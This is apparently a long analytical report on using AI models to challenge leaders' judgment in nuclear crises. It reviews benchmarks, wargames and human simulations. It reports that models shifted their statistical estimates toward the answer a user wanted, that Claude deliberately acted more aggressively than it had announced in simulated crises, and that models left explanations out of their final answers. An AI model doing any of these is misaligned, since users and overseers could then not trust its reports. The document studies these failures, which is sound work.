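Fifteen models then read each case and proposed hypotheses, with evidence for each. Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared two submissions at a time. It considered how well the facts supported each hypothesis, whether the hypothesis went beyond the obvious, and how many distinct directions the list covered. It judged every pair in both orders, because models can favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers turned the verdicts into chess-style ratings that started at 1,500. For comparison, they also entered a reference list drawn from each original document, without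 telling the judge which submission it was.

| Source of the hypotheses | Rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,654 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,653 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,631 | 71% |
| Reference list from the expert document | 1,591 | 58% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,583 | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1,582 | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 (last) | 1,290 | 9% |

The other nine models were two versions each of DeepSeek V4, MiniMax M2 and Gemini 3, plus Qwen 3.6 Max, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the top three models.

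### Whether the models beat the experts

GPT-5.4 wrote the reference lists from the experts' documents, so the table doesn't establish that three models beat the experts. For accident cases, GPT-5.4's instructions were to find the official cause and then write hypotheses at a different level of detail or from another angle, so the reference list isn't what the investigators concluded. The judge never saw the official cause, so a model got no credit for naming it. HypoArena doesn't measure whether the right explanation was on the list, which is what a president would care about most.

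The reference list's rank also depended on the judge and the scoring method. It came fourth with the main judge and seventh with a second judge, MiMo-V2-Pro. When the main judge scored each submission separately from 1 to 5, the list came first. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above it in accident investigations, probably the closest of the six fields to a crisis.

Human experts checked 1,500 of the comparisons, in finance, social science and biomedicine. Their ranking of the models correlated very closely with the judge's in finance (0.97) but much less in biomedicine (0.53). The published expert rankings cover only the models, so they don't show whether people would also have preferred the best models to the reference list.

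The two judging models agreed on only about two thirds of individual comparisons. Their rankings were nearly the same when averaged over hundreds of cases, but averaging can't help a president who has only one case.

HypoArena shows large differences between models. Kimi K2.6 rated nearly 300 points above Kimi K2.5, so an aid's usefulness could depend heavily on which model it runs. Zhong and colleagues noticed that the best models gave more distinct explanations, while weaker ones often blurred several into one vague claim. In the imaginary border war, "tensions are rising" would be useless to the advisers, but they could check "the adversary moved its launchers because it saw our bombers leave their base" against the times of the two movements.

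In a crisis, an adversary may have planted evidence to mislead investigators, which isn't a concern with a faulty valve. The cases were also tidy documents of a little over 2,000 words on average, whereas reports in a crisis arrive one at a time and some of them are wrong.

### Models that use analysts' techniques

Zhong and colleagues also ran the test with 12 structured analytic techniques that the models could choose from and combine. The techniques included ACH, the premortem, devil's advocacy and "red hat" analysis, which means working out how the situation looks to the other people involved.

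Of the 15 models, nine gained points with the techniques and six lost points. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58, but the scores of 11 models changed by less than 30 points. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on the model.

The published ratings suggest that the techniques' effect also depends on the kind of case. With the techniques, 12 of the 15 models did better in accident investigations, but 13 did worse in biomedicine. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 129 points in social science but only nine in accident investigations. One likely reason is that the techniques come from intelligence work, which, like accident investigation, involves explaining an event from fragments. Another is that the research cases asked for a single hypothesis, so a technique for producing several was less useful. The accident results are more encouraging for a crisis aid than the averages, although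 a higher rating means only that the judge preferred the list.

An appendix describes one way the techniques may have done harm, which the researchers call candidate compression. A model works through many plausible explanations in its intermediate notes but leaves most of them out of its final answer. The researchers saw this in several of the logs they read, especially when models used the techniques, but did not measure how often it happened.

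In the border war, a model's notes might include the advisers' three hypotheses and a fourth, that a local commander moved the launchers without orders. If the final answer listed only fear and a first strike, the advisers wouldn't know that the notes had included the fourth. Dropping a hypothesis only to shorten the answer would break Heuer's method, which keeps each hypothesis on the list until there is evidence against it.

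HypoArena may penalise dropped explanations less than a president would want, because its judge was told to prefer a few well-supported hypotheses to many loosely supported ones. A crisis aid could save every explanation from its notes and give its reason for each one it dropped. The president could read the short list while an adviser checks the full one.

### Answers that follow the user's wishes

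Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether models change their conclusions when the user hints at a preferred result. They invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. The mergers raised prices by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and had no effect in the other three. Because they had invented the data, they knew the right answer.

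Researchers gave the same data to 14 models with three requests. In the first, the user wanted to "determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they don't. Most models answered each request 30 times, and the researchers repeated the test with the hospitals relabelled as shops.

The models that were most accurate after the neutral request often shifted most after the third request. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to find none. The other ten models were older or smaller ones from the same four companies. Newer models were generally more accurate but easier to sway. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model's ability to find several ways to analyse the data may also help it find one that gives the desired answer.

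This trend may not have continued. Newer models have replaced the four most capable ones, and a developer could train a model to resist this kind of pressure. The test also involved only statistics, and Allen and Peterson don't claim that the same pattern holds for unstructured judgments, such as those about an adversary's intentions.

One could also object that the models were only following instructions, since "I want to show" is a request for one side of the argument. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful program could present its findings favourably without changing its estimate. An adviser who asks for the best case for a strike should get one, but the request shouldn't change the model's estimate of how likely the adversary is to attack.

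### Why sycophancy is worse in a challenge aid

Everyone in the room probably knows what the president wants to do, and the wording of a question may reveal it to the aid. A bias toward what the president wants would make a recommendation engine give bad advice, and it would make a challenge aid produce only a few weak objections. The president may then conclude that the plan has withstood serious criticism, which could be worse than having no aid.

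A model can also make the opposite error and supply impressive objections to a good plan because the user asked for them. A premortem invites this error by telling the model to assume the plan has failed, so the advisers shouldn't ask in the same conversation how likely failure is.

Allen and Peterson recommend asking a question in neutral, supportive and hostile wordings and comparing the answers. The advisers in the border war could do this in a few minutes. The figures here are invented.

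| Request to the model | Its estimate of the chance of a first strike |
|---|---|
| What do these reports suggest? | 10% |
| Show that the adversary is preparing a first strike. | 45% |
| Show that the adversary is not preparing a first strike. | 4% |

Changing the wording moves this estimate by 41 percentage points. The four reports in the earlier matrix moved even the more suspicious advisers' estimate by only 26 points, from 50 to 24 per cent. The advisers should therefore ignore the model's number, but they could still check any facts it cites. If all three answers had been close to 10 per cent, the advisers would know that the number didn't depend on the wording, though it could still be wrong.

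### Models in the adversary's place

A model could also challenge a plan by playing the adversary and responding to each move. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest a similar use in wargames, where a model would help human players think through an opponent's likely responses. This requires the model to predict the opponent reasonably well.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. Payne scored the actions on a scale where nuclear threats began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but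 not their scores.

In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These predictions were fairly accurate, but some in games with a deadline were badly wrong. In one game, Claude was winning with one turn left and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had held back until then, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Both predictions assumed that an opponent about to lose would behave as it had before. In a real crisis, a similar prediction could reassure a president just before an attack.

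In Payne's third example, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, but GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war by accident. The game randomly replaced some actions with more aggressive ones, and Payne reports that these accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The details imply that GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final nuclear warning in this game, so Gemini's prediction was fairly close to what GPT-5.2 chose.

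*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and criticises the published totals for including them. Payne's results list GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out war in 14 per cent of its games, although it never chose to. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how aggressive a model would be as a stand-in adversary.

News coverage often repeated another figure, that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons. That claim appears in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, while Payne's paper gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats. Both may be correct, because the paper counts tactical nuclear use separately for each side. By that count, about three quarters of the players used tactical nuclear weapons, including by accident.

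The models also misread motives. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, and its recorded reasoning shows that it sometimes did so on purpose. GPT-5.2's assessment attributed this to "poor self-calibration". An aid that made the same error might tell the advisers that an adversary's deception was a mistake.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. A model that played the adversary and never conceded would make every threat look futile and every crisis look as if it could end only in one side's defeat. It would have misled President Kennedy's advisers in 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

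### The adversary's goal has to come from somewhere

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, played a similar game and at first got a much calmer result. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. But the game turned nuclear when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

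League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and their article doesn't name the models. Their players could also make any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Panda and Reddie offer another explanation, that models learn from writing about nuclear strategy that covers threats much more than backing down. In public statements, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

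If the goal matters as much as League and Dawson suspect, using a model as a stand-in adversary has a limitation. The president is trying to find out what the adversary wants, but someone has to give the model that goal or leave the model to infer it. A model told that the adversary wants to win the border war will probably behave like an adversary preparing to attack.

The advisers could get around this by running the model several times, giving the simulated adversary a different motive each time. In one run it would fear for its launchers, in another it would plan a first strike, and in a third it would want to show resolve. The advisers would then look for the first point at which its behavior differed between runs. If it moved warheads out of storage only when planning a strike, they would know to watch for that movement. Used this way, the model can help identify diagnostic evidence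 without having to predict what the real adversary will do.

League and Dawson also found a reason to doubt tests based on history. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened in the game. A model asked about a new crisis might likewise repeat what happened in the Cuban missile crisis. An invented crisis would be a better test.

### Five answers to the same question

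The largest test of models on nuclear questions examined their recommendations, so only some of its findings apply to an aid that challenges leaders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, has 151 scenarios, half of them about how far to escalate a crisis. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

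The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3, ERNIE 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Most were out of date when Scale AI announced the results in December 2026. HypoArena had already tested newer versions of five of them, and Google had replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. A model's five answers to the same question all matched only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, although in under 2 per cent of its answers.

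A president couldn't rely on a recommendation engine whose recommendations varied like this. Variation is less of a problem for a list of hypotheses, and can even help. Suppose a model lists the exercise explanation in 30 per cent of runs. If the runs are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of five will include it (1 − 0.7⁵). The advisers, or the aid, would then have to merge five lists without dropping anything important.

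If a model consistently misses an explanation, running it again won't produce one. League and Dawson compare running one model many times to weighing a steak over and over with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A model from another company may miss different explanations, so running two different models once each might be more useful than running one model ten times.

The benchmark shows little about whether models ask good questions, because its options didn't include requesting more information or sending a private message. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across the benchmark, models that chose it mostly combined the listed actions or added conditions to them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to decide which models are best suited to nuclear decision support.

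### When the country's name changes the answer

Jensen and colleagues also changed which country the models were advising. In otherwise identical situations, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

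The difference between countries may be partly justified. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some of the models' answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark doesn't define correct answers, so it can't distinguish knowledge of a country from prejudice about it.

Advisers also can't assume they know the direction of such effects. In CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, older models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. In the nuclear benchmark, the United States had the lowest rate of nuclear options. The two tests used different questions, so this isn't necessarily a reversal. But advisers who had learned to correct for the first pattern could have made the second worse.

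There is a little evidence about newer models. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) informally tested several with a dilemma in which destroying an enemy missile battery would save 1,000 civilians and kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. When Claude played both sides of a confrontation between the United States and China, it struck in 10 of 12 runs as the United States and in none as China. An American president who used it to simulate China's decisions might therefore underestimate the risk of a Chinese strike.

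A crisis aid could run each question twice, once with the real country and once with an invented one that has the same weapons, alliances and stated policy. If the answer changed, the advisers could ask the model which fact about the real country explained the difference and check that fact themselves.

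## Nuclear simulations with bias warnings and with minutes to decide

A good objection is useless if leaders set it aside. Two simulations with human players give some idea of how leaders in a nuclear crisis might respond. In one, groups received warnings about their possible biases, but the published results don't show whether the warnings helped. In the other, people played a president with minutes to respond to incoming missiles, and most launched nuclear weapons.

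### One crisis played three times

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes the first simulation, which the European Leadership Network ran at a workshop. The participants came from the think tank's network for younger professionals and included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They used an early prototype of a "digital twin", here a computer model of a nuclear crisis and the people handling it. *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) had already presented the idea.

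Each group played the same crisis three times:

1. In the first round, players had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion.
2. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption.
3. The third round kept the disruption and added warnings about where bias could enter. The warnings appeared before the group discussed what to do.

The bias warnings did not recommend anything, so the third round directly tested a challenge aid in a nuclear simulation. The simulation also included a more conventional AI tool that gave predictions and probabilities, often with graphs.

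### What a warning might have said

Pogrebna and Paul don't reproduce the warnings, but they say the warnings come from a framework in Bianco and Paul's *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (2024), written for officials dealing with new technologies in nuclear decisions. According to the European Leadership Network's summary, *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024), the framework combines "guardrails", such as guidelines, training and pledges, with a checklist of open-ended questions for finding and reducing risks.

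Participants also identified seven biases that matter in nuclear crises, and Pogrebna and Paul assign each to a stage of the decision. The warnings below are invented to show how such questions might apply to the imaginary border war.

| Stage | Biases that could enter | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a threat | Filling gaps in the evidence with beliefs | Nobody has seen the warhead store since noon. What are you assuming is happening there? |
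| Interpreting it | Assuming bad faith; seeing one's own moves as defensive and the adversary's as aggressive | You have dismissed the offer of talks. How would a sincere offer look different? |
| Discussing it | Deferring to senior or like-minded people; worst-case thinking | The general spoke first and nobody has disagreed. Did anyone arrive with another view? |
| Deciding | Illusion of control; overconfidence | The plan assumes that the adversary will stop after one strike. What if it doesn't? |

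As Pogrebna and Paul describe them, four of the seven biases on the list encourage escalation or make leaders distrust peaceful signals. Only the description of overconfidence mentions underestimating an adversary, which was Israel's mistake in both 1973 and 2023. An aid based on this list would therefore in effect recommend caution. A designer could balance the list by adding normalcy bias, the tendency to expect things to carry on as usual, which appears in the workshop report's appendix.

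### Selective trust

The participants' most useful observation was that groups tended to treat the prediction tool's output as confirmation when it matched what they already thought. One participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." When the output disagreed with the group's view, it was "more likely to be sidelined than explored". Pogrebna and Paul call this selective trust. Participants thought that people who were unsure of themselves might instead rely on the system whatever its output.

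Selective trust can make people very confident without giving them any new information. Suppose an adviser in the border war thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that the adversary is preparing a first strike. The adviser then receives six independent outputs. Three are each twice as likely if a strike is coming as if it isn't, and the other three are the reverse. They cancel out, so the adviser should still say 65 per cent. An adviser who accepts the first three and ignores the others will reach 94 per cent.

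Some distrust of contrary output is reasonable. A doctor whose thermometer shows 45°C in a cheerful, talkative patient should suspect the thermometer. But the doctor should also distrust that thermometer when it gives the expected reading. According to Pogrebna and Paul, participants recognised that they could be more sceptical of contrary output than of output they expected. Few groups described moments when users would stop to ask what the model assumed, what data it lacked or how they would detect an error in its logic.

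These findings are weaker than the report's summary suggests when it says that the workshop "showed" trust to be highly selective. They are based on what participants said afterwards, partly about their own groups and partly about how they imagined real leaders would behave. Pogrebna and Paul don't report how much participants changed their judgments after seeing outputs they agreed or disagreed with.

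It is also unclear whether selective trust would apply to bias warnings. It might be weaker, because a warning contains no prediction to agree with. But an adviser who favours a strike could still welcome a warning that colleagues are overconfident about the talks and dismiss one about worst-case thinking.

### Why the workshop doesn't show whether warnings help

The groups had already played the same crisis twice before they saw the warnings, so an improvement in the third round could have come from practice and a decline from boredom. They had also spent part of the workshop discussing bias, which a president's advisers probably would not have done just before a real crisis.

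Pogrebna and Paul asked participants whether the warnings had affected their decisions, but don't report the answers, the results of each round or the number of participants. They intended the workshop to start a discussion and describe it as "a beginning", which makes these omissions less serious. But the workshop doesn't provide evidence about whether bias warnings work in a nuclear crisis.

### A trial that would separate warnings from practice

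A better trial would use two different crises of similar difficulty and vary the order. Half the groups would get warnings only in the second crisis, and the other half only in the first. Suppose that, without warnings or practice, 50 per cent of groups correctly judge what the adversary is doing, and that practice adds 10 percentage points and warnings add 5.

| | First crisis | Second crisis | Change |
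|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the second crisis only | 50% | 65% | +15 |
| Warnings in the first crisis only | 55% | 60% | +5 |

The workshop's design resembles the first row, where the 15-point gain combines the effects of the warnings and of practice. The second row lets researchers separate the two. Half the difference between the two rows' changes gives the effect of the warnings, 5 points, and half their sum gives the effect of practice, 10 points. If groups remembered the warnings and applied them to the second crisis, this method would understate the warnings' effect, so researchers should also compare the two sets of groups on the first crisis alone.

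The groups without warnings should get neutral messages of the same length, since a pause might help by itself. The adversary should be preparing to attack in half of the crises. Otherwise, a warning that made everyone more cautious would look like an improvement in judgment. The researchers could measure selective trust by sending every group equally strong outputs for and against its view and recording how far its estimate moved each time.

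Such a trial would need about 93 groups with warnings and 93 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 70 per cent in the first crisis. With four people in each group, that is nearly 750 people. Detecting an improvement of 5 percentage points would take far more.

In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for "experimental wargames" that are simple enough to play dozens or hundreds of times while varying one thing, such as whether players have AI support. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a precedent, the International Crisis War Game. Experts in nuclear and cyber matters spend three hours playing a national security cabinet, and researchers vary parts of the scenario to see how this affects decisions about nuclear weapons. The countries are invented and no opposing team responds to the players' moves, which makes the game somewhat less realistic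 but its results easier to analyse.

### A president in a headset

The workshop groups could discuss their decisions. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, IFSH, instead studied people who had only minutes to decide. They built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card a president uses to confirm their identity when ordering a launch.

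Participants put on a headset and play the president. An alarm sounds, an officer takes them to a secure facility, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes (D'Agostino, 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*). Early warning systems have reported missiles heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the president chooses among retaliatory strikes that would kill 5 to 45 million people. The deadline is when the incoming warheads would destroy America's land-based missiles. In other accounts, the president has seven or eight minutes, perhaps because the evacuation and briefing use up part of the countdown.

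Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations. In 2025 they deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a research archive (Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*), but listed no related publication. The only public results seem to be a seminar summary and remarks in interviews.

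According to the text accompanying Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, two thirds of participants launched, and participants often escalated the conflict even when the simulation had warned them of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Kütt had earlier told The Guardian that "only very few decided not to respond", a remark repeated in VRScout's *VR Game Lets You Launch (Or Not Launch) A Nuclear Strike*. The one third who did not launch are more than "very few", but Kütt was speaking in December 2021, before data collection had ended, so the two accounts may cover different participants.

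A warning about a possible false alarm is much like what a challenge aid might display. Most people launched despite the warning, but we can't tell whether it made any difference unless we know how many launched without one.

Weiner told The Guardian that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. Weiner also suspected that some picked an option just to end the experience. Neither researcher has said publicly how many participants asked questions or proposed something that wasn't on the list. Other researchers could count them from the transcripts, which record what participants did.

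The seminar summary from the Program on Science and Global Security concludes that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally. The share of participants who launched can't support that conclusion, because some strategists think a president should retaliate promptly, and a participant who agreed with them might launch after careful thought. If participants wanted information and could have asked for it but didn't, that would be a better sign of poor reasoning. The participants also weren't presidents, and they knew that nobody would die.

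### Options missing from the list

Weiner has also tested whether people think of options that nobody offers them. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which some people chose among three nuclear strikes, while others also saw the option "don't launch". More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Weiner concludes that people who would have preferred not to launch "didn't have the presence of mind" to ask for a fourth option.

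Another explanation is that people answering a survey assume they have to pick something on the list, whereas a president can ask the general on the line for other options. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente cite the experiment in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* only as an unpublished manuscript, so the size of the effect isn't public.

In a related study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran. Some chose between continuing the war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians, and 28 per cent preferred the strike. Adding a third option, a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000, raised support for using nuclear weapons to 40 per cent, and one respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

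The total among people who saw the smaller strike first and then the larger one hardly changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. They had also answered twice, so the rise in the other group probably wasn't just an effect of asking again. But nobody in this scenario was facing incoming missiles. A few people also moved the other way, with 59 giving up on a nuclear strike altogether after seeing the two side by side.

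Slovic, a psychologist who has studied risk for decades, wants option lists to show "do not launch" and "pause and verify" in the same format as the strikes. Weiner also wants not launching to be listed this way and sees "no harm" in it. Both also campaign for wider changes. Weiner criticises the president's sole authority, and Slovic favours abolishing nuclear weapons. But even a supporter of prompt retaliation could accept the change to option lists, since a president can already decline to launch.

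The list would need careful wording, however, because whoever writes it could steer a tired president without recommending anything. The same decision could be described as "pause and verify," which sounds prudent, or "absorb the attack," which sounds like defeat.

### Contrary information when time is short

Slovic and Lin (2020) argue that fast, intuitive reactions dominate human thinking and may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how people respond to an objection when they have little time.

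In the experiments with AI advice described earlier, late advice seldom corrected the clinicians' mistakes, and Cao and colleagues found that people short of time were more likely to stick to an answer they had already given. The workshop participants reported similar experiences. They said there is rarely time to cross-check every source, so the first impression shapes how people see everything after it. They also found it hard to reopen a question once a group had provisionally agreed.

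This evidence is limited, and none of it comes from leaders under attack. It suggests that a president should hear objections before settling on an answer. That is a problem for designs that make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, because a president who has already committed may not reconsider in the few minutes left.

More information could also make things worse. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) lists, as one of the dangers, that AI will overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 20-word line takes five seconds to read. A full page of objections takes about two minutes, which might be a quarter of the time available.

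### Which jobs fit into minutes

| Job | In the minutes after a missile warning | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Generate rival hypotheses | Show a short list prepared in advance, such as a sensor fault, a cyberattack on the warning system or a test launch | Work out which signs would distinguish them |
| Run a premortem | No time | Do one for each main option, including waiting |
| Argue against the favoured option | Show one sentence beside every option | Debate each option and agree on the sentence |
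| Surface missing information | Show which checks are unfinished, when they will finish and whether the list leaves out an option | Decide which checks would change the decision |

With only minutes to decide, an aid helps most by pointing out missing information. A president can understand in seconds that radar has not yet confirmed the satellites' report, and an officer can check whether that is true. A general warning about bias, such as "You may be assuming the worst," is much less useful because it could be true in a real attack as well as a false alarm, and it gives the president nothing to check.

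An aid can also present rival hypotheses within minutes, because a missile warning has only a few common explanations and analysts can list them years ahead. Listing explanations in advance is much harder for a political question, such as why an adversary has moved its launchers. Arguing against the president's favoured option is riskier, because the president has no time to check whether the argument is sound, and it might come too late if the aid first had to identify that option.

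An aid with room for only two or three lines would have to leave out most unanswered questions. If it showed only those that someone could answer before the deadline, it would hide the president's option to wait for other answers. With seven minutes left, for example, it would show a three-minute radar check but not a ten-minute hotline call. The president could still wait for the call because submarines could probably retaliate after the deadline, so one of the aid's lines should mention the submarines.

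## Objections to challenging leaders by machine

Even an aid that fits into two or three lines could make a leader hesitate at the wrong moment, or make a reckless decision look careful. Both supporters and critics of such aids have mostly argued from past disasters and thought experiments. Changing the design would answer some of the objections, but researchers have tested very few of these changes.

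### The case for a machine that disagrees

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop where experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They concluded that an AI assistant could help leaders by offering unusual ideas, by checking that they had considered the main alternatives, or by acting "to 'red team' preferred strategies". They hoped this would break up groupthink, but warned that leaders with too much faith in the assistant might all converge on its view, which one expert compared to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

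Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler were more hopeful in 2024, arguing that AI's "detached and unemotional analysis" could help leaders understand how a crisis looks to the adversary and find more room for restraint. In the imaginary border war, such an aid might prompt angry advisers to consider what the adversary could have seen just before it moved its launchers.

The boldest proposal comes from *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell of the US Army's Command and General Staff College. They want a "Chief Skeptic" whose main job is to "institutionalize doubt". It would use ACH to confront leaders with rival explanations, and would reject phrases such as "we feel strongly" and demand a probability instead. They think it would have demolished the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction by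 making policymakers consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, they say, it would have asked managers how likely a catastrophic failure was.

Both examples rely on hindsight, and the trials of ACH give little reason to expect that a matrix would have changed the conclusion on Iraq. Asking for a probability might not have stopped the Challenger launch either, because managers could have given a very reassuring one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Asking why the two groups disagreed would have been more useful.

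Woolley and McConnell also describe their machine as "incorruptible", but current language models are prone to sycophancy. They report no test of the idea.

### Options before questions

A president in a crisis has to give an order, even if the order is to wait. A general could fairly complain that the president asked what American forces could do tonight, and the machine instead listed four things nobody knew. An aid that only finds fault could leave the president thinking worse of every option and no closer to choosing one. The clinicians who had 30 seconds to answer decided better with recommendations than with no AI, which lends this objection some support.

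But American presidents already have plenty of options, and AI is producing more. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Maven Smart System, a software platform, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 in a month. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such systems don't deal with "the bigger question" of whether more and faster strikes bring victory.

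Advisers could have asked that question without a machine, and perhaps some did, so the war doesn't show that a challenge aid would have helped. But it suggests that the most important question can go unanswered even when there are many targets to choose from.

Given this objection, an aid should probably attach its questions to the options planners have already written. Beside the option to strike the launchers, it might display "What do we do if four of them survive?", and beside the option to wait, "What would make us stop waiting?" Nobody has tested whether leaders choose better with questions placed this way.

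### Doubt, delay and deterrence

Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that if decisions slow down, the United States could lose the initiative and be left "one step behind the adversary". When they offered the experts at their workshop a hypothetical assistant that proposed military actions, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked. A president's advisers would probably ask the same about a challenge aid during a crisis, which might slow decisions.

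Doubt could also weaken deterrence. If an adversary learns that the president consults a program that raises reasons to hesitate, it may expect no response to an attack. How much this matters depends on what the adversary stands to lose. Suppose it gains 10 by seizing a border town if the United States does nothing, and loses 30 if the United States responds. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of a response is below 25 per cent, because at 25 per cent the expected gain (0.75 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 30).

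The adversary would still stay out if the aid lowered the chance of a response from 90 to 70 per cent, but would attack if the chance fell from 30 to 20 per cent. If the adversary would lose 1,000 from a response, as it might from nuclear retaliation, even a 1 per cent chance is enough to deter it. The objection is therefore stronger for limited threats than for the threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind. But a threat to use nuclear weapons over a border town may have so little credibility that losing even a small amount matters.

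One reply is to do most of the challenging in exercises before a crisis, when delay does no harm. Advisers who had used the aid on a dozen invented crises would know its faults, and could fix weak plans in advance. Chivvis and Kavanagh think prior experience and training could decide whether AI helps or harms. *Surviving the Unmanageable* argues that leaders need to develop "Security Dilemma Sensibility" before a crisis, which means recognising that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that one's own moves may have caused that fear.

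Some of the benefit of exercises may not last. Sharon Weiner, who helped create the virtual-reality simulation, told Scientific American that people in a crisis "forget all the things you tell yourself you're going to remember". Exercises should therefore be stressful as well as frequent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. No published trial has shown that exercises with a challenge aid improve judgment.

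### Too much to read

A challenge aid could add to the overload that Slovic and Lin warn about. They also point out that accurate information can do harm. In the military exercise they imagine, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official mistakes the movement for a threat. A challenge aid might prevent that mistake where better sensors wouldn't, but it would do so by giving the official more to read.

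Their argument also suggests that an aid should use its few words to raise objections about things the advisers have stopped thinking about, rather than to add another detail about the launchers. Immediate goals such as saving troops can crowd out everything else, while famine, mass displacement and the collapse of health care after a nuclear war feel remote.

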